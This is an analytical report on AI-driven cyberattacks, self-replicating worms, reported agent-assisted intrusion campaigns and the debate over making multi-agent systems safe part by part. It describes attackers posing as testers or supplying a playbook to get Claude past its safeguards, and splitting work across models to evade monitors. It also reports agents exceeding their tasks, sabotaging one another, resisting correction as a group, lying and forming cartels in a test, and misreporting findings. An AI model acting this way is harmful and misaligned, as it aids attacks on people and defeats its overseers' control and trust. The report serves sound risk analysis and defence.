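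A worm of this size would still have little computing power. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, had more than two million machines at its peak. Anthropic estimates that a fleet that large could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, but would have only as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre graphics processor from 2022. But a worm wouldn't need much computing power to cause harm. Mirai used weak devices to flood an important internet company with traffic, which made Amazon, PayPal and Twitter unreachable for many users.

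### Noise, patching and isolation

Moving a large model around a network also creates a lot of traffic. In May 2026 the AI safety group Palisade Research reported that several models had exploited planted flaws in a test network and copied a model, with its scaffold, onto another machine. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, called such test environments "soft jelly". He thought that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would almost certainly give the attacker away.

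This objection is stronger against a worm that carries a large model to every machine it infects than against one that calls on a model elsewhere. Most machines in the Toronto experiment had no graphics processor and needed only the worm's own program and a connection to a machine that could run the model. That connection is also a weakness, because defenders can look for its traffic or block it. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a variant in which the worm uses stolen accounts to reach a commercial model. This worm would not need to carry a model, but the model's provider could notice the misuse and close the accounts.

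Patching the one flaw that a fixed worm depends on stops it entirely, but an adaptive worm can try other weaknesses. Each fix still lowers the adaptive worm's success rate, as in the example with five weaknesses, and on a well-maintained network the rate might be low enough for the worm to die out. A careful administrator could have fixed almost all the weaknesses in the Toronto experiment, such as old flaws, default passwords and bad settings. Household devices are harder to protect. Centrum.cz reports that some of the boxes Kimwolf used had left the factory with the control port open.

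Guan and colleagues also recommend wider use of network isolation, which divides a network into sections and tightly limits what can pass between them. Isolation reduces the number of machines each copy of the worm can try to infect. If the worm in the earlier example could reach only four machines a day instead of ten, its *R* would fall from 2 to 0.8. Isolation could also cut infected machines off from the graphics processors they need. The Toronto experiment didn't test either defence, so it can't show how much isolation a company would need.

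### Doubts about the evidence

Guan and colleagues have sensibly withheld parts of the worm's design and restricted its code to prevent misuse, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment until a planned scheme for vetted researchers exists. The paper was also still under peer review when it appeared. Anthropic sells AI, and Engadget notes that AI companies often use alarming claims about their products as marketing. The two studies don't confirm each other, because one used powerful processors and real exploits while the other used weak devices and open ports.

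Bailey expects self-replicating models eventually but is unconvinced by Anthropic's demonstration. He calls the exploit trivial and objects to the term "self-replicating", partly because the model was split across devices instead of copied whole onto each one, as a worm is. He thinks better models will mostly take over work that people who build networks of hijacked devices already do. "It's not going to do new stuff," he told Engadget. On this view, the model reduces the human work an existing capability requires, which could still affect the balance between attackers and defenders.

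Government tests provide some separate evidence. RepliBench, an earlier set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divided self-replication into obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters out, installing them elsewhere and staying there for a long time. None of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat then, though they succeeded at many of the parts. By December 2025, success rates on AISI's self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get access to new computers and keep it. The Toronto worm got access by breaking in and had no trouble keeping it, though nobody was trying to remove the worm.

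## The argument from scale to catastrophe

A worm can reach millions of machines and do little harm. Getting from large numbers of capable systems to a catastrophe takes a longer argument. A catastrophe here means something like many deaths, or the loss of power, water or hospital care across a country for weeks. The argument has six premises:

1. Systems that join a general model to specialist tools can run whole intrusions.
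2. Copies of these systems are cheap enough to run in thousands.
3. Many targets share the same flaws.
4. Attacks outpace repair.
5. Someone directs the systems to do harm, or the systems exceed their instructions.
6. The harms add up to a catastrophe.

### 1. Combined systems can run whole intrusions

General models with standard hacking tools have already taken over AISI's simulated company networks from start to finish. The best evidence from real networks comes from three campaigns that people ran with the help of AI agents.

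Anthropic detected the earliest of them in mid-September 2025. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. An operator entered a target, and Claude divided the attack into small jobs for other instances of itself, such as scanning a network or testing passwords. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences, and each job looked legitimate on its own.

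The group combined a general model, Claude, with specialist software. Nearly all the tools were ordinary open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers, and most of the group's own programming went into connecting them to Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours surveying a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

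Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, so it may have missed work the group did by other means. The estimate is also weak evidence of how important each action was. People chose the targets and decided when to start attacking, when to use stolen passwords and what data to take. Only "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check what it reported. These details all come from Anthropic's own investigation.

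Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the next campaign when it found an unknown attacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible files. By Gambit's account, the attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* reports that 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands and Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands on government computers. The attacker claimed to be looking for flaws as part of a legitimate bug bounty. Claude objected when told to delete logs, because an honest tester has no need to hide. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past the safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

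Some alleged victims dispute this. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit also published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to seek attention. But Anthropic investigated the claims, banned the accounts and confirmed that someone had bypassed Claude's safeguards. Dragos, an industrial security company, also examined more than 350 files from the attack. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the AI tools did most of the technical work, but that the attacker broke into several victims' systems manually.

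The most recent campaign was against Taiwan. Dream, another Israeli security firm, found an online archive of almost 1,400 files from a four-day attack in early July 2026. Infobae's *Hackers vinculados al régimen chino usaron agentes de IA para vulnerar sistemas* (2026) summarises Dream's findings. The attackers' system ran up to eight agents at once, examined 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. It repeatedly re-ranked its possible routes, and when one failed, it started another agent to search the internet for an alternative. The attackers built it from two freely available scaffolds, Hermes and OpenClaw. Dream couldn't tell which model the agents ran on.

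Dream didn't name the victim and declined to share its data with Reuters. A day after Dream's report, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that overseas attackers had used AI agents such as OpenClaw against government agencies in July (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). The ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI assistance, whereas Dream called the attack "near-autonomous". CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as saying that such a system also needs careful adjustment by its builders. Dream is the only source for the numbers of accounts and records.

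Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that "there's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose the target and set the objective. That is a good reason not to call these attacks fully autonomous, but it does little to weaken the larger argument, which allows for a person directing the systems.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved with the same tools but no model, so the campaigns can't show how much combining the two added. The campaigns also relied heavily on familiar weaknesses. I think combined systems can run most of an intrusion into a poorly defended organisation if a skilled person makes a few of the decisions.

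### 2. Copies are cheap enough to run in thousands

The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardened range cost $168, so a thousand such runs would cost about $168,000, which many criminal groups could afford. Agents can also work faster than any human team. At its busiest, GTG-1002's system made several requests per second.

None of the three campaigns ran anywhere near a thousand copies, though. The system in Taiwan ran eight agents at once. The nearest example is the 1,200 or so agents that shared OpenAI's message board, and they ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense.

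Human attention is one limit on scale. In Anthropic's example, a person spent two to ten minutes on every one to four hours of Claude's work. One operator could supervise six intrusions at a time at ten minutes per hour, or 120 at two minutes per four hours. A thousand simultaneous intrusions would need about 9 to 167 operators working without a break. The attacker in Mexico was much busier, typing roughly one prompt for every five commands.

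False reports add to this work, because it is hard to automate judging whether a document is valuable or already public. But a saboteur doesn't have to read data before destroying it, and so could skip most of the reviews that a spy needs, as long as the extra mistakes didn't reveal the attack.

The supply of computing power may be a tighter limit. Each copy of a model is cheap to run, but thousands of copies of a commercial model are conspicuous to its provider. Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 because of its sustained activity and banned the accounts. An attacker using an open-weight model avoids that monitoring but has to find hardware. Hijacked household devices don't help much, because even millions of them have little computing power.

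### 3. Many targets share the same flaws

Suppose attackers target 1,000 organisations, and each has an independent 1% chance of being breached. About ten will be breached, and more than 30 is extremely unlikely. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same program, and there is a 1% chance that attackers find a flaw in it before anyone fixes it. Usually no organisation is breached, but one time in a hundred all 1,000 are. The average is ten in both cases, but only the shared flaw creates a realistic chance of many organisations being breached at once.

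Shared flaws are common, and the Slammer worm spread by exploiting only one. In February 2026 researchers at Amazon said that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries, Claims Journal reports. Organisations also share bad habits, such as leaving default passwords unchanged, and an attacker can exploit those without finding a flaw in any program.

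But a shared flaw also lets one fix protect everybody who installs it. And organisations that use the same firewall can have very different networks behind it, so an attacker who gets through still has to find the important machines in each one. A general model could help with that. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that in Mexico, Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for working inside the victims' networks, and kept revising it as the attacker learned what worked.

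An adaptive system also depends less on a shared flaw, because it can look for a different weakness in each organisation. That would increase the average number of victims, but whether one organisation was breached would depend less on whether others were. A steady series of break-ins gives defenders more time to learn and recover than a collapse on a single day.

### 4. Attacks outpace repair

The "offence-defence balance" compares how much attackers and defenders have to invest to win (*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). People also use the term for the damage attacks do or how hard they are to carry out (*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character*, 2025), so writers who agree on the facts can still disagree about the balance.

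In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders in cyber security both invest more, the extra investment tends to help attackers if the total is low and defenders if it is high. This is because any fixed system has a finite number of vulnerabilities, so defenders who search hard enough can eventually leave attackers with very little to find.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *p* of them. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only those they found and defenders missed, which on average number 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). On a machine whose owner never installs the fixes, attackers can use every flaw they find.

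| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws on an updated machine | Usable flaws on a machine without fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

Better search tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help defenders. But attackers may need only one flaw to get in, and even when each side finds 99%, there is a 63% chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw. On the machine without fixes, better tools never start to favour defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes this point about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, arguing that the result favours defenders only if they invest.

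The example leaves out some important factors. If both sides use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders who search first. But new versions of a program bring new flaws, so the supply doesn't run out as it would if the program never changed. Garfinkel and Dafoe's results also varied widely between technologies. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker.

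Evidence from 2026 suggests that finding flaws has sped up more than fixing them. The rise Epoch AI found in recorded vulnerabilities is partly good news, because software makers can start repairing flaws once they know about them. But when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, makers had fixed almost none of the flaws the model had found.

AI can also write fixes, but people still have to review them, which takes time. In Zhang and colleagues' test of Claude Code, more than a third of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong.

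Somebody then has to install the fix. A hospital can't restart its machines whenever it likes, and it may need to check that an update doesn't break its medical software. WannaCry exploited delays like these. CISA's three-day deadline for US government officials doesn't show how long they actually take. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a study by Ee, Rosen and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites industry averages of about 48 minutes for an intruder to move to a second machine and three days to take data out. An office that meets the deadline could still lose its data before it installs the fix.

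Defenders have other advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and they can watch for unusual activity or isolate machines to stop an intruder who has got in through an unfixed flaw. Dragos recommends such monitoring because it expects prevention alone to become less effective. But defensive tools may also help attackers. A published fix, for instance, can show them where the flaw was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that defensive tools can shift the balance in unpredictable ways.

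So attacks probably outpace repair at organisations that update slowly, but may not at those that update quickly. Ee and colleagues name regional utilities and healthcare providers as examples of slow updaters, and these are among the organisations whose failure would hurt people most.

### 5. Someone directs the systems to do harm, or they exceed their instructions

Ee and colleagues study what they call a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA), an AI system that can run a sustained hacking campaign against well-defended networks without human supervision, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or better. At a minimum, it should match what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. Ee and colleagues distinguish between a HACCA as a tool, which someone uses for spying, theft or sabotage, and as an actor, which its operators can no longer direct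 or shut down.

Under this definition, a HACCA would have to be skilled at hacking and also set up its own computers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid shutdown and improve its methods. GTG-1002's system falls well short, because people approved its important steps and supplied the infrastructure it ran on.

Ee and colleagues suggest that HACCAs might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. Their target is a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a human professional a month, or about 192 working hours. For software engineering, they start from GPT-5.2, which managed tasks of 6 hours and 34 minutes. Reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings, which at seven months each gives late 2028. For hacking, they start from 1 hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours then takes 7.2 doublings, which at eight months each gives the second quarter of 2030.

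The starting point for hacking already looks out of date. By May 2026, the newer Mythos Preview was finishing AISI's 20-hour attack in most attempts. Starting from that result, the same calculation gives the summer of 2028. However, the attack was on only one undefended network, and the result isn't directly comparable with the set of tasks behind the original figure.

Ee and colleagues call their forecast a rough sketch. The trend may not continue, and the tests leave out skills such as staying hidden for months. A 50% success rate may also be too low a standard for steps an attacker can try only once. When Ee and colleagues required an 80% success rate, GPT-5.2's limit fell to 55 minutes. But where an attacker can retry failed steps without consequence, a cheap model with a low success rate could be dangerous sooner than the forecast implies.

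Many people are willing to direct such systems. Ee and colleagues expect governments to be the first to use HACCAs, followed by criminals and less capable states as costs fall. But most of them don't want a catastrophe. Spies want lasting access, criminals want to get paid, and governments have to worry about retaliation. The premise becomes more plausible if the tools reach terrorist groups, which have fewer of these reasons to hold back.

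A system could exceed its instructions if an agent pursues a goal its operators didn't intend, an enemy takes over its control channel, or many agents interact and produce results nobody planned. The Hugging Face intrusion is the best real example, since the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. In a milder case from Mexico, the attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment until Claude identified a water utility's control systems as a valuable target.

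Going beyond instructions for a few days is much easier than surviving without an operator. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Ee and colleagues think that early HACCAs are unlikely to escape control for long, because they would have to support themselves while several parties tried to shut them down.

### 6. The harms add up to a catastrophe

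The attack on the Monterrey area's water utility is a useful test of this premise because the attacker got close to critical equipment. After breaking into the utility's office network in January 2026, the attacker had Claude survey it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

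Even a working password would not have been enough to cause serious physical damage. An attacker also has to understand the equipment well enough to know which commands are harmful, get past any safety devices, and do the damage before staff notice and take over by hand. Dragos says that current models provide no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and that it hasn't seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. According to the reports on Taiwan, the agents scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses, but scanning does not itself interrupt the power supply.

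Damage to computers is also usually temporary. An organisation with good backups can wipe and restore its machines, though this may take weeks and cost a great deal. NotPetya was extremely costly but not a catastrophe in the sense used here. Backups can't undo the theft of records, but even a thousand thefts of personnel files would do less harm than a failed power grid.

Software can be used for physical sabotage, however, as with Stuxnet, a worm built to target control systems at Iranian nuclear facilities. Simultaneous attacks can also do more harm than the same attacks spread over months. If one hospital loses its computers, ambulances can take patients to the next one, but if every hospital in a region loses them at once, there is nowhere nearby to send patients, and more of them may die. Attacking power and water at the same time would slow recovery further. This is the best case for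 the premise, but it depends on simultaneous attacks succeeding against many different systems, and none of the campaigns so far has come near that.

Ee and colleagues describe another route to catastrophe that doesn't require the harms to add up. A government might use autonomous agents against an enemy's military networks and accidentally affect systems connected to the command of nuclear weapons. The enemy could mistake this for the start of an attack and have little time to check. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks rarely risk escalating into armed conflict, and they are uncertain how likely this scenario is.

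Several experts are more worried about people who misuse AI than about agents that escape control. Ee and colleagues consider the dangers of a rogue HACCA more speculative than those of one used as a tool, though possibly more serious. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer need specialised knowledge of industrial systems. The failed attempt in Monterrey suggests that he overstates this, but Claude did recognise the right server for someone who apparently wouldn't have known to look for it. A person who wants to cause physical damage can also choose the target, wait for the right moment and bring in an engineer for the parts that the model can't do.

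## Whether a system can be made safe part by part

Someone planning physical damage could build an attack system from parts that their makers have each tested and found safe. Two opposing views start from the idea that joined parts can do more than any part alone. On one view, tests of separate parts are little evidence about the whole, so somebody has to test the combination. On the other, dividing abilities among limited specialists is itself a way to make AI safer.

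### Why tests of the parts are not enough

Spera's theorem shows that two safe systems can reach a forbidden capability together. Spera, whose methods are the subject of a provisional patent, concludes that no component design, however careful, can prevent this. That conclusion is too strong even within Spera's own framework, where a group is unsafe only if its combined capabilities include every member of some minimal unsafe set. If a designer lists all of these sets, picks one capability from each, and withholds the chosen capabilities from every component, no group of those components is unsafe, however large it is. In the three-node example, withholding *u*₁ from both systems would be enough.

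So a system can be made safe part by part in principle, but only if the designer has a complete list of dangerous combinations and nobody else later adds a capability that completes one.

Behaviour can also change when agents interact. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept human correction can resist it as a group. He also describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents in a shared codebase slightly different goals, telling some to convert it to one programming language and some to another. Neither instruction was harmful, but the agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. A test of one agent alone would have missed this, because the conflict arose between agents with incompatible instructions.

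### Drexler's case for limited services

The best-known argument for the second view predates most of the systems in this debate. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler expected general intelligence to come instead from a large collection of services that each do a bounded task. One of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task.

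Drexler uses translation as an example. The best possible translation system might contain extensive knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then stop. It wouldn't need long-term plans. He concludes that a system can have very broad knowledge without having broad aims.

Dividing the work among services also gives developers places to intervene. They can limit each service's information and computing power, decide which other services it can communicate with, and test a stable version before release. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents Drexler's proposal as a network in which one service's output can be another's input. One service might supply a model of the world, another a plan and a third a decision. Together the services can be very competent, although each has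 limited resources and only a short-term goal.

That competence is what worries people who hold the first view. Drexler's proposal works only if narrow systems become far more capable when joined. He denies that the combined system must have goals of its own, but this is mainly an argument about keeping control of AI. A system's lack of goals offers less protection against a person with bad intentions. In the hospital example, one service could find flaws, another could survey the network and a third could plan. Even if each stopped as soon as it finished, someone who called them in the right order would still get the patient records.

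Drexler accepts much of this. He writes that AI services could empower bad actors and help people build the dangerous agents he hopes to make unnecessary. He also warns that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and calls for more study of when this would happen.

Drexler's claim that broad agents offer "no compelling value" over a collection of services has held up less well. The general models that took over AISI's simulated networks used ordinary hacking tools, but a single model did work that he might have expected to need several specialised services.

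### Bounded multi-agent systems

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues make a more recent version of the argument in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They call an agent "bounded" with respect to a set of goals if limits on its information, design, resources or permitted actions stop it from achieving all of them perfectly, or from pursuing them without giving something up. A bounded agent can still be excellent at a few things. A calculator, for example, is nearly perfect at arithmetic but can't prove a theorem.

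The limit has to be on a resource that the system's performance depends on. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess programs. One looks up the current position in a table of past positions and plays the move that worked best before. The other searches ahead from the current position. Extra computing time during a game improves only the second program, and extra memory for past games improves only the first. Capping the wrong resource would leave a program playing as well as before.

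In the systems Hyland and colleagues propose, each agent has a defined job, and designers control what passes between agents. For example, a company's AI assistant should not give a single agent access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication all at once, a combination that *Unsafe Only in Combination* identifies as dangerous. But dividing these abilities among three agents isn't enough if the agents pass messages freely. The agent that reads web pages could pass a hidden instruction to the agent with the private data, which could then pass the data to the agent that sends messages out. Safety depends on checking the messages, and dividing the system into agents only creates places to put those checks.

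Hyland and colleagues argue that the connections between agents are valuable. An inspector can read a message between two agents more easily than the internal activity of one large model. A designer can let one agent propose an action and require another to approve it, or give one agent knowledge and another the authority to act. Developers can also test a narrow agent against a short specification of what it may receive, produce and use.

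An approval check helps most when its mistakes are independent of those made by the agent it checks. Suppose a planner proposes a harmful action in 10% of cases and a checker misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of cases end in a harmful action. If both are copies of a model with the same blind spot, the checker may miss every harmful action the planner proposes, leaving the rate at 10%. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, because copies can fail together.

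*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* is a position paper that relies largely on argument and on comparisons with firms, markets and living organisms. It concedes that a group of simple agents can behave less predictably than one complicated model, and that some work, such as open-ended research, is hard to divide. It also concedes that limiting an agent doesn't fully separate good uses from bad ones, because planning and technical knowledge are useful for both. Finally, it acknowledges that an orchestrator with access to everything would bring back the single powerful system the design is meant to avoid, and suggests limiting the orchestrator too, or having several that check one another.

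Incalmo is a harder case for Hyland and colleagues, because it closely resembles a bounded system. Its model could choose among only five tasks, yet the model succeeded on far more networks this way than with free use of a command line. Incalmo's designers chose the limits to make attacks succeed, whereas Hyland and colleagues would choose them to prevent harm, for instance by leaving out the program that takes data from the network. So safety depends on which abilities the designer leaves out, and dividing a system into limited parts can just as easily make it more dangerous.

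### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

A simpler proposal is to limit one trait of each system. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) depicts artificial general intelligence as the overlap of three traits: autonomy (acting without direction), generality (the breadth of tasks a system can attempt) and intelligence (how well it does them). On this view, systems with all three are the hardest to control, so developers should limit at least one.

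Many useful systems lack one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower acts on its own but is neither general nor intelligent. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and skilled, but it could only drive, so it would be very unlikely to escape human control. It could still kill people in a crash, so these three properties account for only some of the ways a machine can be dangerous.

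Developers can limit autonomy by confining an agent to a closed environment or requiring a person to approve its actions. They can limit generality by keeping a subject out of the training data or training the model to forget it. They can limit intelligence by using a weaker model when the task doesn't need a stronger one.

Joining systems can restore the missing trait. Mayhem was autonomous and very good at finding flaws, but it wasn't general. A chat model without tools is general and fairly intelligent, but it can't act. A scaffold that connects them produces a system with some of all three traits, even though each part would have passed a test that required one trait to be missing. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the assembled system, or every part would have to lack the same trait. For example, if every system in a group needs a person's approval before acting, the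 group is still under human control as long as nobody replaces the approval step with a program.

### When someone else joins the parts

The limits a designer puts on a system apply only to people who use the designer's version. Hyland and colleagues list limits such as a restricted set of actions, a fixed computing budget, a permission system and a ban on outside communication. The operator or the scaffold usually enforces these, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model and writes a new scaffold for it starts without them.

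Knowledge that the model never learned is different, because any copy of the model's parameters will lack it too. Someone can try to add the knowledge through further training, which takes data, skill and computing power. But it may be easier to supply it from outside, much as the exploit library did when Luo and colleagues tested Gemini on a flaw newer than the model's training data.

The provider of a commercial model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. But it sees only what its own model does, and a customer can split harmful work among several systems so that each handles only a harmless part. Anderson cites a demonstration by Makins and colleagues that this defeats monitoring agents one at a time, and he says that, to his knowledge, all current monitoring is done that way. Anthropic did eventually detect GTG-1002, but the jobs it connected had run on its own model.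 Connecting jobs that ran on three companies' models and one open-weight model would be much harder.

The case for part-by-part safety is most convincing when one organisation builds the parts, joins them and runs the result. A hospital that buys a closed system of limited agents can reasonably rely on those limits, but they may not protect it from an attacker who has built a different system from similar parts.

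### What current tests cover

Tests already cover some combinations. AISI's results from Zero Energy, for example, are for a general model combined with standard hacking tools. This makes sense because nearly everyone who uses these models for hacking will connect them to such tools. Danger thresholds in a company's safety framework or a government's code of practice should also specify both the model and the tools.

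Anderson wrote on 26 August 2026 that system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities and risks, contain almost no tests of groups of agents. The two exceptions he found were the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which includes some basic tests of what groups can do, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents compete in business. He doesn't list the cards he checked, and his organisation promotes research on multi-agent risks, so the claim needs to be checked with an independent count.

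Even if he is right about the system cards, developers do run other group tests. Anthropic published its experiments with shared forums and joint projects separately from its cards. But those experiments mostly measured how well agents cooperated, and outsiders would expect to learn from a system card whether a group of copies crosses a danger threshold that one copy doesn't.

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market, shows that group tests can be useful. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began lying, forming illegal cartels and refusing refunds there. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to that training combined with some business-specific training, and it disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either. A test without competitors could not have caught the cartels, because an agent can't form one by itself.

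### Too many combinations to test

If testing the parts separately isn't enough, evaluators could test combinations of them. A system with 20 components has 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 / 6), and 1,048,555 groups of two or more (2²⁰ − 21).

To estimate the cost roughly, suppose each run costs $168, the median for a successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Twelve runs, about as many as AISI used, would cost about $2,000 per combination. But if all twelve failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 failures in a row, at about $50,000 per combination.

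| Combinations of 20 components | Number | Cost at 12 runs each | Cost at 299 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 190 | $0.4 million | $9.5 million |
| Triples | 1,140 | $2.3 million | $57 million |
| All groups of two or more | 1,048,555 | $2.1 billion | $53 billion |

A government could afford to test every pair of the 20 components, and perhaps every triple, but 20 is unrealistically few. Testing all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 models and tools would cost about $1 billion, even at 12 runs each. The estimate also leaves out the work of joining the parts, which can take a lot of engineering, as it did with Cicero. A tester who joined two parts carelessly might wrongly conclude that the pair was harmless. Each pair can also be joined in several ways, and every new component adds more combinations to test. Adding one component to the original 20 would create 20 more pairs and 190 more triples.

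Testers can narrow the search by looking for combinations that supply a known missing stage. In the five-stage example, they would first measure each component at each stage, which takes 100 fairly short tests for 20 components. Suppose six are general models that are weak only at finding flaws, and three are good at finding flaws. Testers would then fully test only the 18 pairs that combine one from each group. At 299 runs per pair, this would cost about $0.9 million, a tenth of the cost of testing every pair. The list of pairs would shrink as general models improved and fewer had a weak stage.

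This method can find only the gains that testers already know how to look for. It would not have predicted that OpenAI's agents would use a software store as a message board, because storing software isn't a stage of an intrusion. Spera's minimal unsafe sets have the same limitation.

Another shortcut is to test all 20 components together. If the full set fails at a dangerous task, that is weak evidence of safety, because a smaller group might still succeed. An extra part can make a system less capable, for instance by disrupting the orchestrator. If adding a part never had this effect, one series of tests could replace a million. A success by the full set is more informative, since the testers can then remove parts one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

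The most practical approach is probably to keep a few of the most effective known attack systems and test each new model or tool in them before its release. This would take a handful of tests per component, each in a well-built system. It would miss components that are dangerous only in a completely new design, so testers would still need to reserve some of the budget for open-ended attempts by skilled people.

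### Who could answer for the combination

Hyland and colleagues argue that dividing a system into parts makes it easier to assign responsibility, because investigators can change or remove a part and see whether the harm still occurs. This works when one part is faulty, but works badly when the harm depends on several parts that all worked as intended. In the five-stage example, the pair completes the intrusion 37% of the time. Removing the specialist lowers this by 35 percentage points, and removing the general model lowers it by almost 37. These reductions add up to about 72 points, nearly twice the total, so they can't be shares of the blame.

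A better question is who could have known about the danger and prevented it. The developer of a general model can test it with common tools and with the best known attack systems. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can also respond to misuse after release. For an open-weight model, the decision to release is the last real opportunity for control, which is a reason to expect more testing beforehand. But no developer can foresee every tool that someone might connect to a model.

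A toolmaker usually has a weaker duty. Defenders need fuzzers and network scanners, and someone who wrote one years before capable language models existed could hardly have predicted what a model would do with it. The duty is stronger if the toolmaker advertises the tool for use with AI agents, or learns that attackers are using it that way and could restrict the dangerous part without much hindering defenders.

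The integrator joins the parts, so it is the first who can test the whole system. This makes it the best candidate for a legal duty to test it, at least when the integrator is a company selling a product. That duty is harder to impose on volunteers who publish a free scaffold without knowing which models people will run in it. The attackers in Taiwan built their system from two such scaffolds, which made them integrators themselves.

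The operator chooses the targets and decides what access the system gets. An operator who attacks a hospital on purpose is plainly responsible, but may be anonymous or protected by a foreign government. A careless operator is easier to hold accountable. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was the developer, integrator and operator. If four separate organisations were involved, each could say that its own part had passed every test.

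According to Hyland and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act places its heaviest obligations on broad general-purpose models. They suggest that specialised agents might face lighter requirements, which they see as a useful incentive to build safer systems. But a company could then avoid the heavier obligations by joining ten lightly regulated specialists into a system as capable as a heavily regulated model, unless regulators treat the joined system as a new product and require tests of what it can do as a whole.
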